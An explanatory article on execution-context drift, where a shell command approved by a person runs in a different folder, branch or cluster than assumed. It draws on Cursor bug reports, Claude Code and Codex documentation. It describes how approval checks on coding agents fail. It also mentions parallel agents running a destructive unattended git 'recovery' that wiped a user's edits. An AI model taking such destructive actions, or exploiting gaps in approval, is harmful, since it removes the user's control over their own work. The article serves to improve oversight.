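# Execution-context drift: when an approved shell command acts on something else

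## How surroundings decide what a shell command does

A shell is a program that reads a line of text, such as `git status`, and starts other programs. Coding agents are AI systems that write code and do much of their work by running shell commands on a user's machine or server. Since a bad command can delete files or take a service offline, many of these agents ask a person for approval first, and the person usually decides by reading the command's text.

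A shell command's text often does not fully determine what the command does. The same line can delete a test service or a live one, depending on the folder where it runs, the settings the program inherits and the active account. A command's execution context is everything outside its text that determines what it does. Execution-context drift is a difference between the context the approver relied on and the context in which the command ran.

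### From a proposal to a running process

A language model only produces text, so a separate program has to turn its replies into actions. Joshi (2026), in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, calls this program the harness. It sends the model a request, reads the reply, runs the requested commands, sends back the output, and repeats until the work is done. Before each command, a checker in the harness decides whether the command may run without the user's approval. If it may not, the harness asks the user.

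Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, includes a sample approval prompt in its documentation. The prompt contains a short description ("Run the test suite"), the command `npm test`, a note that the command requires approval, and four answers: yes, yes without asking again for `npm test` commands, yes with a switch to automatic review, and no. It has no line for the folder, the git branch or the active account. The model writes the description, so the description isn't independent evidence either. Joshi lists a dangerous command with a calm, model-written reason as one of the known failure cases.

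After a command is approved, the harness passes its text to a shell. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) describes a shell tool that runs the text through `/bin/sh -c` and takes the working directory as a separate input. The working directory is the folder from which a process resolves relative file names. If the model doesn't specify one, the tool uses the workspace root. A person who reads only the command therefore doesn't see which directory it will run in.

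GNU's *3.1.1 Shell Operation* lists the steps that Bash, a widely used shell, then follows in order. Bash splits the line into words, replacing any alias (a shorthand for other text) as it does so. It parses the words into commands, fills in variables and file-name patterns, sets up any redirection of input and output, and executes the result. To find the program for a bare name like `kubectl`, Bash normally searches the folders listed in a variable called PATH. The program starts as a new process that inherits the shell's working directory and exported variables, according to the copy of the Bash manual at manpagez. These environment variables are named text values that pass from one process to the next.

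### One command, six changes

`kubectl` is the command-line tool for Kubernetes, software that runs programs across a group of machines called a cluster. The command `kubectl delete -f app.yaml` removes the resources listed in `app.yaml` from a cluster.

Dana, an invented developer, works in `/home/dana/shop/web` on the git branch `main`. The `app.yaml` there lists two resources, both called `web`. One keeps copies of a website running, and the other gives the site a network address. The file doesn't specify a namespace, which is a named partition of a cluster. Dana's settings point to the cluster `staging`, the namespace `shop` and the account `dana-dev`. An agent proposes the command, Dana approves it, and it removes the test copy of the website, as intended. In the table, one of these conditions changes at a time, while the text of the command stays the same.

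| What differs | Value when the command runs | What the command removes |
|---|---|---|
| Working directory | `/home/dana/shop/billing` | The billing service on `staging`; that folder has its own `app.yaml` |
| PATH | `/home/dana/shop/tools` comes first and holds a wrapper script, also named `kubectl`, that sends everything to the cluster `demo` | The website on `demo` |
| KUBECONFIG variable | `/home/dana/.kube/prod.yaml` | The live website |
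| Alias | `kubectl` stands for `kubectl --namespace partners` | Another team's `web` on `staging` |
| Active cluster and credentials | Cluster `prod`, account `dana-admin` | The live website, under an account with the right to delete it |
| Git branch | `cleanup` | The test website and everything else in `shop`, because this branch's `app.yaml` also lists the namespace itself |

The working directory and the git branch both affect what `kubectl` reads. File names on the command line are relative to the working directory, according to Kubernetes' *Organizing Cluster Access Using kubeconfig Files*. Switching branches is less visible because git puts another version of the project in the same folders, so `app.yaml` keeps its path but its contents change.

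`kubectl` chooses a cluster by first finding its settings. It uses the file given by a `--kubeconfig` flag, or else the files named in the KUBECONFIG variable, or else `config` in the `.kube` folder of the user's home directory. It then looks in those settings for the current context. (Kubernetes uses "context" for a saved combination of cluster, namespace and user, which is narrower than execution context.) Dana's command has neither a `--kubeconfig` nor a `--context` flag, so values outside its text decide which cluster it acts on. The credentials also determine whether the cluster carries out the command. If `dana-dev` has no right to delete anything in production, the same mistake ends in an error message.

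In Claude Code, shell aliases can affect the agent's commands as well as those a person types. Anthropic documents that the tool loads the user's shell startup file and applies the aliases in it to the agent's commands, so a shorthand that Dana wrote for personal convenience two years ago can change a command after it has been approved.

### Effect as a function

All of this fits on one line:

effect = f(text, context, state of the target)

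Context determines which target a command acts on, but the target's state when the command arrives can matter as much. According to the Kubernetes reference page for *kubectl delete*, the command doesn't check resource versions, so if someone else submits an update just as the deletion goes in, that update is lost along with the resource. Approving a command fixes only its text, the first argument of f, while the context and state can still change.

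In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that proposes `make clean && make` in two workspaces that differ only in their Makefile, the file that defines what `make clean` does. In one, the command deletes a build folder, which the next build recreates. In the other, it deletes the source code and the repository's history. The researchers then built 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking command calls a tool with destructive code inside, and tried six existing approval systems on them. Each of the six let harm through in at least 35.3 percent of the tasks. Their own system, which runs each command in a sandbox and inspects the effects before keeping them, let harm through in 7.8 percent.

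The judges in that experiment were programs, and the researchers planted the harm on purpose, so these rates aren't estimates of everyday risk. But the same logic applies to a human reader, who also has no grounds for answering differently when two texts are identical.

### Three kinds of drift

An approved command involves three contexts: the one the approver assumes (B), the actual one at approval (A), and the one in which the command runs (R). Drift means that B and R differ.

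Sometimes B matches A, but the context changes after approval. Dana approves the command while `main` is checked out, and someone switches the folder to `cleanup` before it runs. Some parts of the context can change more easily than others. Each process has its own variables and working directory, so a program that the shell starts as a separate process can't change the shell's. The checked-out branch, the contents of `app.yaml` and the current cluster are stored in files, which any program with write access can change at any time.

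In other cases the context doesn't change, but it was hidden or misreported at approval, so B never matched A. For example, Dana may have set KUBECONFIG in a terminal that morning and then started the agent from it. The rules about what carries over between commands can produce the same mismatch, because they differ between tools, even tools from one company. Anthropic's *Bash tool*, a component for developers who build their own agents, keeps one shell process alive, so variables set in one command are still there for the next. Claude Code runs each command in a separate process, so the variables are lost. Suppose the transcript has `export KUBECONFIG=staging.yaml` on one line and the delete command on the next. A reader would expect the deletion to hit `staging`, and with the Bash tool it does. In Claude Code that setting is gone by the time the delete command runs, and `kubectl` uses whatever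 settings it would have used without the export.

Claude Code has another rule for directory changes. In the main session, a `cd` carries over to later commands only if the command succeeds in the foreground and ends inside an allowed folder. It never carries over in subagents, the helper agents that a main agent starts. Few people will have this rule in mind when they approve a prompt.

The remaining kind of drift comes from standing approvals, which are given once and let matching commands run later without a new prompt. The harness reuses the approval in another context, so drift can occur even if nothing changes and nobody is misinformed. Claude Code saves a "don't ask again" rule for a shell command at the root of the git repository. The rule then applies to later sessions anywhere in that repository, including subdirectories and worktrees, which are additional folders with their own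 checked-out branches. If Dana saves a rule for `kubectl delete -f app.yaml` while working in `web`, it also covers the same text in `billing`. Joshi describes three widths for such approvals: the exact command, a prefix, or a whole tool. Even an approval for the exact command fixes only its text. Claude Code's allow rules don't match a command that begins by setting a variable outside a known-safe list, but this check misses inherited variables because they don't appear in the command text.

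*When the Approved File Is Unchanged* (Hossen, 2026) gives evidence of how often reusing an approval would matter in practice, though only for changes to file contents. Across 20 public repositories, 542 commits (saved snapshots of a project) changed a file that an approved run reads, and 296 of them, or 54.6 percent, left the approved file unchanged. All 542 came from ordinary development, with no attacker involved. One repository supplies 130 of the 296, and without it the share drops to 43.6 percent. Hossen studied mostly deployment workflows and picked cases where the approved file depends on others, so the share for agents' commands in general is probably lower. An allow rule that matches only command text is weaker than the check Hossen measured, because it would stay in force after all 542 commits.

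### The gap between check and use

In computer security, the time-of-check to time-of-use gap is the interval between checking a condition and acting on it, during which the condition can change. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) takes this definition from a 1996 paper on file access by Matt Bishop and Michael Dilger and applies it to agents, where the gap occurs between one tool call and the next. When a person approves a command, the check happens as they read the prompt, and the use happens when the process starts and opens its files. Most of this literature assumes an attacker who exploits the gap, but the definition in *Mind the Gap* also covers an ordinary outside process that happens to change something, which is enough to cause an accident. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) uses "evaluation–execution gap" for a slightly wider idea,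 in which the policy or the approver's authority may also have changed by the time the action runs.

People at a terminal have this gap too, but it is short, and they usually chose the folder and the account themselves a moment earlier. The gap is longer with agents. *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (2026) reports a mean delay of 6.51 seconds between an agent's look at the screen and its next action, over ten desktop tasks. That excludes any wait for a human, which can be far longer. Of the five harnesses for which Joshi reports how long a prompt stays open, four set no limit. There's a decent reason for this, since a timeout would answer on the person's behalf, but it means that a prompt from before lunch can be approved after lunch, on a machine where other work has gone on in between.

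Dana might also have two approval prompts open at once, one for `git checkout cleanup` and one for the delete command, and read both while `main` is still checked out. Either command would be fine alone, but if the harness runs the checkout first, the delete command runs on `cleanup` and deletes the whole namespace.

Long sessions make the problem worse because the command that set the context may be a hundred commands back, or in a conversation that Dana saved last week and has just resumed. Parallel agents also make it worse because they can share a context. Claude Code runs subagents in the background by default and shows their permission prompts in the main session, labelled with each subagent's name. The label helps Dana see which subagent made the request, but subagents working in one folder still share a checked-out branch, and those running under one user account normally read the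 same default `kubectl` settings. When one of them switches the current cluster to `prod`, it switches it for the others.

A July 2026 survey, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, found only two papers on the gap in agents. One, by Lilienthal and Hong, uses simulated banking, travel and office tasks, and the other concerns web browsers. Neither measures shell commands that wait for a person's approval.

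### Drift and plainly wrong commands

Suppose Dana asks an agent to delete the test website, and it proposes `kubectl delete -f app.yaml --context prod`. If Dana approves, the command deletes the live site. This is not execution-context drift, because the command text already specified the wrong target, and anyone who read it closely could have objected.

If the same text would still have done the damage in the context the approver relied on, the command was wrong. Otherwise, the cause was drift. The two need different remedies. Closer reading of the text can't catch drift, but it can catch a wrong command, at least in principle. (Anthropic reports that users approve 93 percent of Claude Code's prompts, which Wu and colleagues cite, but the figure doesn't measure how many of those should have been rejected.) A harness that ties each approval to its context can catch drift but not a wrong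 command, so it would run the `--context prod` command exactly as approved.

Some cases fall between the two. A delete command that names no cluster is arguably already a bad command on any machine that can reach production, because its text is incomplete even if it isn't false. The agent may also share the approver's mistaken assumption about the current folder or cluster, and so write a short, relative command that leaves it unstated.

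## Working directories in Cursor that differed from the ones reported

A harness can remove some of this ambiguity by having the agent state the folder alongside the command. In Cursor, a code editor with a built-in coding agent, the agent runs commands through the Shell tool, and each call can include a `working_directory` value. From April 2026 on, users reported that the tool ignored this value and ran the command in a different folder, while the footer printed after the output still showed the folder the agent had requested.

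The first report, *`Shell` tool does not reliably honor `working_directory`*, concerns version 3.1.10 and a project with a subfolder called `backend`. The user had the agent run `pwd`, which prints the current directory, with `working_directory` set to `backend`, but the command printed the project's root folder. A one-line Python program that looks up its own directory gave the same result.

Cursor's staff first suspected the model, because past directory problems had more often come from the way models formatted their tool calls. They asked for the request IDs, to look up what the model had sent, and for a test with a second model. The user supplied one ID from GPT-5.4 and one from Claude Opus 4.6. In both cases the model had sent the right folder, but Cursor had run the command in the workspace root. This is better evidence than most bug threads contain, because it comes from the company's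 own records and rules out the most likely alternative explanation.

Nothing changed between the request and the run, so this is the hidden or misreported kind of drift. Anyone who relied on the requested folder already had the wrong directory when the request was made.

### Two reproductions

The second thread, *Shell tool working_directory parameter silently ignored in multi-root workspaces*, opens with a report of files created in the wrong repository. The user had 20 folders open in one Cursor window (a multi-root workspace). The report uses two of them, the git repositories `repo-a` and `repo-b`, with `repo-a` listed first. The user asked for a small folder tree in `repo-b`, and the agent sent one command with `working_directory` set to the full path of `repo-b`. The command used `mkdir` to make a folder called `subdir-1` with two folders inside it, `touch` to put an empty placeholder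 file in each of the two, and `ls` to list the result. The listing looked right, and the footer gave `repo-b` as the current directory. But in a later call `pwd` printed `repo-a`, and the whole tree was there instead of in `repo-b`.

The final `ls` couldn't have caught this error, because all three parts of the command use relative paths. They all ran in the wrong repository and succeeded there. An `ls` of the absolute path would have failed immediately.

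Another user in the thread ran a cleaner test on version 3.17.8, under Ubuntu 24 and with 17 folders open. The first folder was `project_alpha`. The test consisted of four calls:

1. `pwd`, with `working_directory` set to `project_beta`, printed `project_alpha`.
2. `pwd`, with `working_directory` set to `project_gamma`, also printed `project_alpha`.
3. A command that began with `cd` to `project_beta` and then ran `pwd` printed `project_beta`, and git agreed.
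4. `pwd` with no directory given, directly afterwards, printed `project_alpha` again.

The second call shows that the problem wasn't limited to one folder. The third shows that the sandbox wasn't blocking `project_beta`, since the shell could reach it. The fourth shows that the shell's directory and variables didn't persist between calls, although the footer also stated that they would. An agent that relied on that statement and ran `cd` in one call and a git command in the next would have run the git command in `project_alpha`, even without using the faulty parameter.

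### From version 3.1.10 to Grok Build

Users reported the fault on at least seven versions. The last row comes from a separate thread, *Shell `working_directory` parameter doesn't affect things inside the sandbox*. The dates are build dates, and the reports came days or weeks later.

| Version | Build date | System | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1.10 | Not given; reported in April 2026 | macOS | `pwd` meant for `backend` ran in the project root |
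| 3.1.15 | 15 April 2026 | macOS | The same, after an update |
| 3.1.17 | 19 April 2026 | macOS | The same on a test release; the folder tree went to `repo-a` |
| 3.5.17 | 20 May 2026 | macOS | Git commands meant for one repository ran in another |
| 3.11.13 | 10 July 2026 | macOS | A `git reset` meant for one worktree moved another worktree's branch |
| 3.17.8 | Not given | Ubuntu 24 | The four-call test |
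| 3.18.9 | 27 August 2026 | Linux | Commands meant for a subfolder ran outside it |

In April, Cursor's staff thought that Nightly, the test release, might already contain a fix. The user who had filed the first report installed it, but the test failed as before. Staff confirmed this from their logs and escalated the problem. In the multi-root thread, they wrote that they had found the root cause, that the desktop team was working on a fix, and that they would follow up once it shipped. As of 23 November 2026, they had not followed up in the thread.

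The fault lasted at least four months, and nobody has publicly confirmed a fix, though one could have shipped since August without anyone returning to the thread. SpaceX, which bought Cursor in August 2026, renamed it Grok Build at the end of November, but the new name doesn't settle whether the fault remains. *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported that the product keeps Cursor's agent harness, and *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (AlternativeTo, 2026) adds that the same harness now powers SpaceX's terminal tool. If the fault is still in the harness, it may now affect that tool too. However, *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting* (Smith, 2026) describes a rebuilt agent architecture, and the rebuild could have removed the fault.

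Staff didn't give the cause in the thread. One user noticed that Cursor ignored the directory when a call asked for less than full permissions, which fits the August report, whose title mentions the sandbox. Perhaps Cursor starts sandboxed commands in a different way that drops the directory. The July report doesn't fit this guess, because the commands that ran in the wrong directory were the ones that needed approval.

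These reports don't show how often the fault occurred, because people who don't hit a bug don't write about it. Several users could reproduce it on demand, so it wasn't a rare accident of timing on their machines. However, a staff member who tried an up-to-date version in April couldn't reproduce it.

### An empty log that looks like an answer

The user behind the four-call test had encountered the fault during real work. They had asked the agent to review part of `project_beta`, and it ran `git log` to list the commits that had changed a path there. Git looks for a repository in the working directory and then in the directories above it. Because the working directory was actually in `project_alpha`, Git searched that project's history for a path that had never existed in it, and printed nothing. Empty output from `git log` normally means that the path has no history. A check on whether a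 folder existed went wrong for the same reason. The agent redid both after it ran `pwd` and noticed the mismatch.

With no footer at all, an empty log would have had two obvious explanations: the path has no history, or git looked in the wrong place. One `pwd` would have decided between them. The footer appeared to rule out the second explanation, so there was no reason to run it. Yet the footer only repeated the requested value, and would have read the same wherever the command ran:

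P(footer shows `project_beta` | ran in `project_beta`) = P(footer shows `project_beta` | ran elsewhere) = 1

The two probabilities are equal, so seeing the footer shouldn't change anyone's estimate of where the command ran. A reader who takes the footer for a measurement becomes more confident without having learned anything, which is why a false report is worse than none. In the user's words, "a wrong cwd that is reported honestly is recoverable" (cwd means current working directory).

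Even a visible error may not undo the effect. In *Shell working_directory ignored in multi-repo workspaces*, the May report on version 3.5.17, a user asked about a commit that existed only in `repo-B`, after warning the agent that the workspace root was a different repository. The user wrote that git often can't find the commit in such cases and says so, which at least makes the failure visible. But the agent then searches all branches, looks through worktrees, downloads updates and even questions whether the user has remembered the commit's ID correctly. Two checks that didn't rely on the footer exposed the fault. The agent read the file in which `repo-B` records its current branch and found a different branch from the one `git status` had reported. A listing of the environment variables then showed `repo-A` as the shell's directory.

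A later report in the multi-root thread describes a slightly different problem. The user asked the agent to inspect a repository called `rocci-app`, and its first git listing came from a sibling called `rocci`. The agent hadn't passed a `working_directory`, so fixing that parameter wouldn't help here. Without one, the tool started in the first folder of the window, so the repository depended on a folder order that the user had probably never thought about.

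### Reporting the real directory, or refusing to run

The user who ran the four-call test asked Cursor for three changes, in order of priority. The first was to take the footer's directory from a real `pwd` after the process starts, or remove the line. The second was to start the process in the requested folder, or fail without running the command. The third was to correct the statement that shell state persists. The first and third change only what the tool reports, so they could ship early, and the user thought those two alone would prevent most of the wasted sessions.

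That order seems right for commands that only read, since the agent sees the wrong folder in the footer and runs the command again. For commands that write, an accurate footer comes too late, because the folder tree is already in `repo-a`. It also comes too late for the person approving the command, who decides before there is any output, so only the second request protects them.

Both are a little harder to carry out than they sound. The May report asked for a `pwd` after the command finishes, while the later one asked for it after the process starts. If the command itself contains a `cd`, the two can differ, and only the earlier value gives the folder that the harness chose. As for refusing to run, a harness can refuse only if it notices that something is wrong. Cursor's evidently didn't, since it went ahead without an error. A dependable version would look up the new process's actual directory,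 compare it with the requested one and start the command only if they match. (Symbolic links, which give one folder several paths, complicate the comparison.)

Cursor's approval prompt did not always show the working directory. In *Cursor IDE terminal approval requests*, Jack_Williams1 asked Cursor to display it because approving commands without it felt unsafe. Staff agreed, and explained that every Shell call included a working directory but the prompt didn't show it. The user later closed the request because the latest version did.

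That is an improvement, but it depends on the value being correct. A prompt appears before the process exists, so it can only show the folder where the harness is set to run the command. Suppose Dana has `web` and `billing` open in one window, with `web` first. The agent proposes `kubectl delete -f app.yaml` with `working_directory` set to `billing`, which is due for removal. If the prompt shows the requested folder, Dana reads `billing` and approves, but under this fault the command runs in `web` and deletes the website. Rechecking the stored value just before execution wouldn't help, because it would still be `billing`.

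### Putting the directory in the command

Users worked around the problem by starting every command with `cd` and an absolute path instead of using the parameter, as in `cd /home/dana/shop/billing && kubectl delete -f app.yaml`. Cursor's staff called this the most reliable approach until a fix arrived. With this prefix, the shell changes to the named directory wherever the harness started it, and the approver can see that directory in the command.

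The `&&` is important because it runs the next command only if the `cd` succeeded, whereas a semicolon would run it regardless. This protection ends at the next semicolon, so in `cd /x && make; rm -r build` the deletion runs even if `/x` doesn't exist. The path determines only the folder the command starts in. The checked-out branch, the contents of `app.yaml` and the active cluster can still differ from what Dana expects.

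The main weakness is that the agent has to remember the `cd` every time. One user wrote a hook, a script that Cursor runs before each tool call, to deal with this and hadn't noticed the problem since. But the same user warned that, because of another bug, Cursor uses the output of only one such hook when more than one is installed, and which one varies. Adding an unrelated hook could therefore remove the first one's protection.

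### Directories that carry over and directories sent with each call

Cursor's tool accepted a working directory with each call, but it also told the agent that a `cd` would carry over to later calls. Other products rely more on one of these two designs.

Anthropic's Bash tool uses a single long-lived shell, so a change of directory carries over to the next command. Claude Code reproduces this behavior only for successful foreground commands. Suppose Dana's session covers all of `/home/dana/shop` and is currently in `web`, and the agent runs `cd ../billing && npm test`. If the tests pass, the next command starts in `billing`. If one fails, it starts in `web`. If the tests exceed their time limit, two minutes by default, Claude Code normally moves them to the background and the session stays in `web`. So if the next prompt contains `kubectl delete -f app.yaml`, Dana has to know how the tests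 went to know which `app.yaml` the command refers to.

Claude Code reports some of these outcomes. According to Anthropic's documentation, when a command ends outside the allowed folders, the tool returns to the project folder and adds "Shell cwd was reset to" and the folder's path to the result. A command that moves to the background gets a similar notice. Unlike Cursor's footer, these notices describe what the harness actually did with the session's directory. However, they appear in the previous command's result, and Anthropic's sample approval prompt has no line for the directory.

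Users can turn off the carry-over by setting `CLAUDE_BASH_MAINTAIN_PROJECT_WORKING_DIR` to 1. The blog post *If you find Claude Code struggle with working dir* recommends this because the model gets confused when an earlier `cd` is still in force. It should also help the approver, because commands then start from the project folder and the agent has to write any other folder into the command, where Dana can see it. Claude Code can still move a whole session into another worktree, and it asks first only if that worktree is outside its own worktree folder.

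A working directory that carries over between commands mainly allows drift after approval, when an earlier command finishes and changes the session's directory while a later prompt is waiting. The directory can also go stale. In *Agent gets confused when shell tool points at directory it removes*, staff confirmed another Cursor bug to Keith in July 2026. Moving or deleting the folder that the agent's shell is in makes commands hang or fail silently.

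Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, is closer to the other design. According to OpenAI's *Codex App Server*, a client program, such as an editor extension, sets the working directory when it starts a conversation and can replace it at each new user request. Mercer writes in *Codex Keeps Asking for Approval?*, a guide from the software vendor Aident, that the shell tool also accepts a directory with each command. If every call specifies its own directory, an earlier `cd` can't redirect a later command. The context can still be hidden or misreported if the harness drops the value, as Cursor did, or fills in an unexpected default.

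In May 2026, canvrno-oai fixed a fault that could start Codex in the wrong folder when a local Codex server was already running, unless the user had named a folder with the `--cd` option. When a user resumes a session, the saved folder may also differ from the current one. A code change titled *Ask for cwd choice when resuming session from different cwd (#9731)* makes Codex prompt the user to choose between them. Version 0.149.0, released on 20 August 2026, added the commands `/pwd` and `/cd` to show and change the folder during a session. *Working Directory Commands in Codex CLI v0.149.0* (2026) explains that `/cd` also moves the agent's write permission to the new folder and loads that folder's instructions, but leaves the environment variables unchanged. After a switch, the agent may therefore run one project's code with another project's version of Python.

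When Codex needs approval, its server sends the client the command and the working directory as separate fields, so the person sees the directory only if the client displays it. Codex apparently also ties some standing approvals to the folder. Mercer describes a bug report of 8 August in which a user chose "Allow for this session", changed directory, ran the same command and got a second prompt. According to the report, this happened because Codex records the working directory along with the command for each approval. The user found the extra prompt annoying, but it would have stopped Dana's approval for `web` from covering `billing`. The broader option, which allows every command with a certain beginning, works in any folder. OpenAI hadn't confirmed this analysis when Mercer wrote, and might still decide that the second prompt is a fault.

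Mercer tells Codex users to pass the folder through the tool's parameter and keep `cd` out of the command, because the extra text can interfere with matching against saved approvals. Cursor's staff gave the opposite advice. Mercer's approach is tidier when the harness applies the parameter. Running `pwd` once with the parameter set to a folder other than the default will show whether it does, at least for that kind of call.

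## A git reset that moved the wrong branch

Running a command in the wrong directory can do more damage with git, because many git commands change the current branch without naming it. In July 2026, a Cursor user reported that a reset and a merge meant for one branch had rewritten another.

### HEAD and the commands that depend on it

A branch in git is a name that points to one commit, called its tip. HEAD is a file that records which branch a folder has checked out. It contains either a branch name, in a line such as `ref: refs/heads/main`, or a commit ID (*how head works in git*, 2024).

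Several common commands use HEAD to find their target:

- `git commit` adds a commit on top of the checked-out branch and moves the branch to it.
- `git merge origin/main` brings the work in `origin/main` into the checked-out branch. (`origin` is the usual name for the copy of the repository on a server, and `origin/main` is the local record of where that copy's `main` last pointed.)
- `git reset --hard origin/feature` moves the checked-out branch to the commit that `origin/feature` points to, and overwrites the files to match.
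- `git push` with nothing after it sends the checked-out branch to the server. By default it goes to the linked branch there, and the push stops if the two names differ, according to Git's manual.

The reset moves whichever branch HEAD points to, and `origin/feature` is only the source. The command is especially easy to misread because `origin/feature` is the only branch name in it, so a person approving it could assume that `feature` will change.

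### Undoing a change to the wrong branch

Git keeps a reflog, a record of where each branch has pointed. `dev@{0}` is the current tip of `dev`, `dev@{1}` is the tip before the last move, and so on. Git also saves the previous tip as `ORIG_HEAD` before a reset or a merge. With these records, a user can reverse most mistakes that haven't been pushed to another machine.

| Command run on the wrong branch | How to undo it | What may be lost |
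|---|---|---|
| `git commit` | `git reset --soft HEAD~1` takes the commit off the branch and keeps its changes | Nothing |
| `git merge` | `git reset --merge ORIG_HEAD` returns to the old tip and keeps uncommitted edits | Normally nothing |
| `git reset --hard` | Find the old tip in the reflog and reset to it | Uncommitted edits, and possibly files that git wasn't tracking |
| `git push` | Push the old commit back, which usually requires force | Control over copies that other people have already fetched |

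The reflog exists only in the local repository, and by default Git keeps its entries for 90 days, or 30 if the branch's current history no longer includes the commit. The 30-day limit usually applies after a bad reset, because the reset removes the lost commits from the branch's history.

Uncommitted edits are harder to recover. In *Agent parallel subagents overwrite dirty worktree / destructive git recovery wastes tokens*, Cursor's staff told a user that git usually can't bring back work wiped by `git reset --hard` or `git clean`. They suggested trying the editor's file history and the operating system's restore points.

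### Two worktrees, one wrong folder

The July report, *Shell tool working_directory parameter silently ignored in multi-root workspaces*, describes a repository with two worktrees. The main folder, shortened here to `/repo`, had `dev` checked out, and `/repo-feature` had `feature`. The agent ran `git reset --hard origin/feature` and then `git merge origin/main`, both with `working_directory` set to `/repo-feature`. Cursor ignored that setting and ran both commands in `/repo`.

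In the drawing, D and E are the old tips of `dev` and `feature`. M is the merge commit, which joins F, the tip of `origin/feature`, with G, the tip of `origin/main`.

```
Before      /repo           HEAD -> dev     -> D
            /repo-feature   HEAD -> feature -> E

Intended    /repo           HEAD -> dev     -> D
            /repo-feature   HEAD -> feature -> M

Actual      /repo           HEAD -> dev     -> M
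            /repo-feature   HEAD -> feature -> E
```

Neither command produced an error. Worktrees have separate HEADs but share one set of branches, so `origin/feature` exists in both folders and the same command is valid in either. When Cursor mixed up two unrelated repositories, git could often at least report that a commit didn't exist.

The reflog of `dev` is good evidence that the commands ran in the wrong place. It had two new entries, a reset to `origin/feature` followed by a merge. Git writes these entries itself when a branch moves, so they don't depend on Cursor's unreliable footer.

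They also show the way back. The old tip D is now `dev@{2}`, so `git reset --hard dev@{2}`, run in `/repo`, puts the branch back. But the repair has its own traps:

- In `/repo-feature`, the same command would move `feature` to D.
- Reflog numbers count back from the latest move, and the repair is itself a move. Afterwards `dev@{2}` means F, so an agent that runs the command a second time puts `dev` back on the wrong commit.
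- ORIG_HEAD doesn't help here. The reset saved D under that name, but then the merge replaced it with F.

It's safer to copy D's commit ID from the reflog first and use that.

The user also wrote that the mistake changed another session's files while that session was working. They didn't mention any lost edits, but the hard reset would have overwritten any uncommitted changes the session had made to tracked files in `/repo`, and the reflog couldn't restore them.

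The server's copy survived because git rejected the next push as "non-fast-forward". Git normally moves a branch on the server only if the new tip descends from the old one. The user didn't give the push command, but it was presumably a push of `dev`, and M didn't descend from the server's `dev`. The rejection was partly luck, because if every commit on the server's `dev` had also been in `feature` or `main`, the push would have been a valid update and would have published the feature work on `dev`. The rule prevents a push from discarding commits, but not from updating the wrong branch. An agent that responded to the rejection by adding `--force` would have removed that protection.

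### Did approval affect where the commands ran?

According to the user, read-only commands such as `git branch --show-current` often ran in the requested folder, while the commands that needed approval (the reset, the merge and `git checkout -B`) ran in `/repo`. If that's right, an agent can check its location, get the correct answer, and still have its next command run somewhere else.

I don't think the report establishes this, though.

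The read-only commands ran in the right folder "frequently", but not always, and other users in the thread had plain `pwd` calls run in the wrong one. In this session, the commands that changed something were also the ones that needed approval, so either property, or something else that varied with them, could explain why they behaved differently from the read-only commands. A misplaced reset is also easier to notice than a misplaced read, because it leaves a reflog entry.

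Another user in the thread, who had a similar problem with a worktree, believed that Cursor ignored the directory when a call's `required_permissions` value was not `all`. This conflicts with the first user's report, because calls with full permissions seem the most likely to need approval, and by this explanation they should run in the right folder. Both users may have described their own sessions correctly, since their versions and settings could differ, but neither observation shows a cause.

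Running `pwd` four times with `working_directory` set to `/repo-feature` could show which explanation is right. The four runs would cover full and limited permissions, each with and without an approval prompt. If only the approved calls print `/repo`, the July user was right, and if only the calls with limited permissions do, the other user was. Nobody in the thread posted such a test. Until someone does, a check in one call isn't good evidence of where the next call will run.

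### Several agents in one checkout

When agents share a folder, the branch can change without any software fault. In *Sessions silently switch git branch when another session opens a different branch*, a user of Cursor 3.10.20 described leaving one session open on `main`, starting a second on another branch, and returning to find that the first had switched too. The user had seen this for at least a month and asked Cursor to treat it as a serious bug.

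Cursor's staff replied that this was how a single folder behaves, because all its sessions share one checkout.

Suppose Dana has the `fix-header` branch checked out, and an agent proposes `git reset --hard HEAD~1` to discard that branch's last commit. While the prompt is open, a second agent runs `git checkout main` in the same folder. Dana approves, and the command removes the last commit from her local `main` branch instead. The prompt could have shown the correct working directory throughout, because the directory never changed.

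A person or agent can also start work from the wrong branch. In *How my AI dev squad almost shipped each other's commits*, EClawbot Official describes a near miss in a checkout that several coding agents shared. One agent had left its feature branch checked out. The author then created a branch for a one-line style fix with `git checkout -b`, which starts from HEAD unless the command names another starting point, so the new branch included that agent's unfinished commit.

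`git diff --stat` listed only the style fix, because it doesn't include earlier commits. Just before pushing, the author found the extra commit with `git log --oneline origin/main..HEAD`, which lists commits on the current branch that aren't in `origin/main`. The solution was to recreate the branch with `origin/main` as its explicit starting point. The post also advertises the author's platform for running such agents, but the mechanism is ordinary git behavior that anyone can reproduce.

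Requiring approval for each command helps only partly. In the case of the wiped edits, Cursor's staff explained that parallel subagents had made conflicting changes in one folder, and that a destructive "recovery" then ran unattended. They advised the user to turn on approval prompts. A prompt would have given the user a chance to stop the command, but the text `git reset --hard` doesn't show whether the folder contains changes that another agent still needs.

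### What separate worktrees solve

Cursor's staff recommend a worktree for each parallel task. JetBrains, which makes the coding agent Junie, gives the same advice and warns that parallel sessions don't isolate files by themselves. Each worktree has its own files, HEAD and index (the list of changes prepared for the next commit), so a checkout in one worktree doesn't change the branch in another. By default, Git also refuses to create a worktree for a branch that another worktree has checked out.

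But worktrees still share a good deal:

- **Records of the server's branches.** If one agent runs `git fetch`, `origin/feature` can move for every worktree. A reset to `origin/feature` that Dana has already read may then go to a newer commit.
- **The stash**, where git sets aside uncommitted changes. One agent's `git stash pop` can apply changes that another agent put there.
- **The repository's settings**, by default, including the server addresses that `git push` uses.
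- **Standing approvals in Claude Code**, which normally outlast even the worktree where the user gave them, according to Anthropic.

Worktrees also don't separate anything outside the repository, such as a database or a cloud account.

When a session runs in a worktree, Claude Code blocks a shell command if the working directory is in the main checkout, or if Claude Code can't verify that it isn't. It also blocks commands that redirect git to the main checkout through `cd`, `git -C` or a variable such as `GIT_DIR`. Before using a worktree, it checks that the folder's git records don't lead back to the main checkout, because if they did, an ordinary `git reset --hard` in the worktree would act on the main checkout.

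Checks like these should have stopped the July commands if they used the directory where the process would start, not the one the agent requested. The checks don't track every file a command writes, so `cp` can still overwrite a file in the main checkout.

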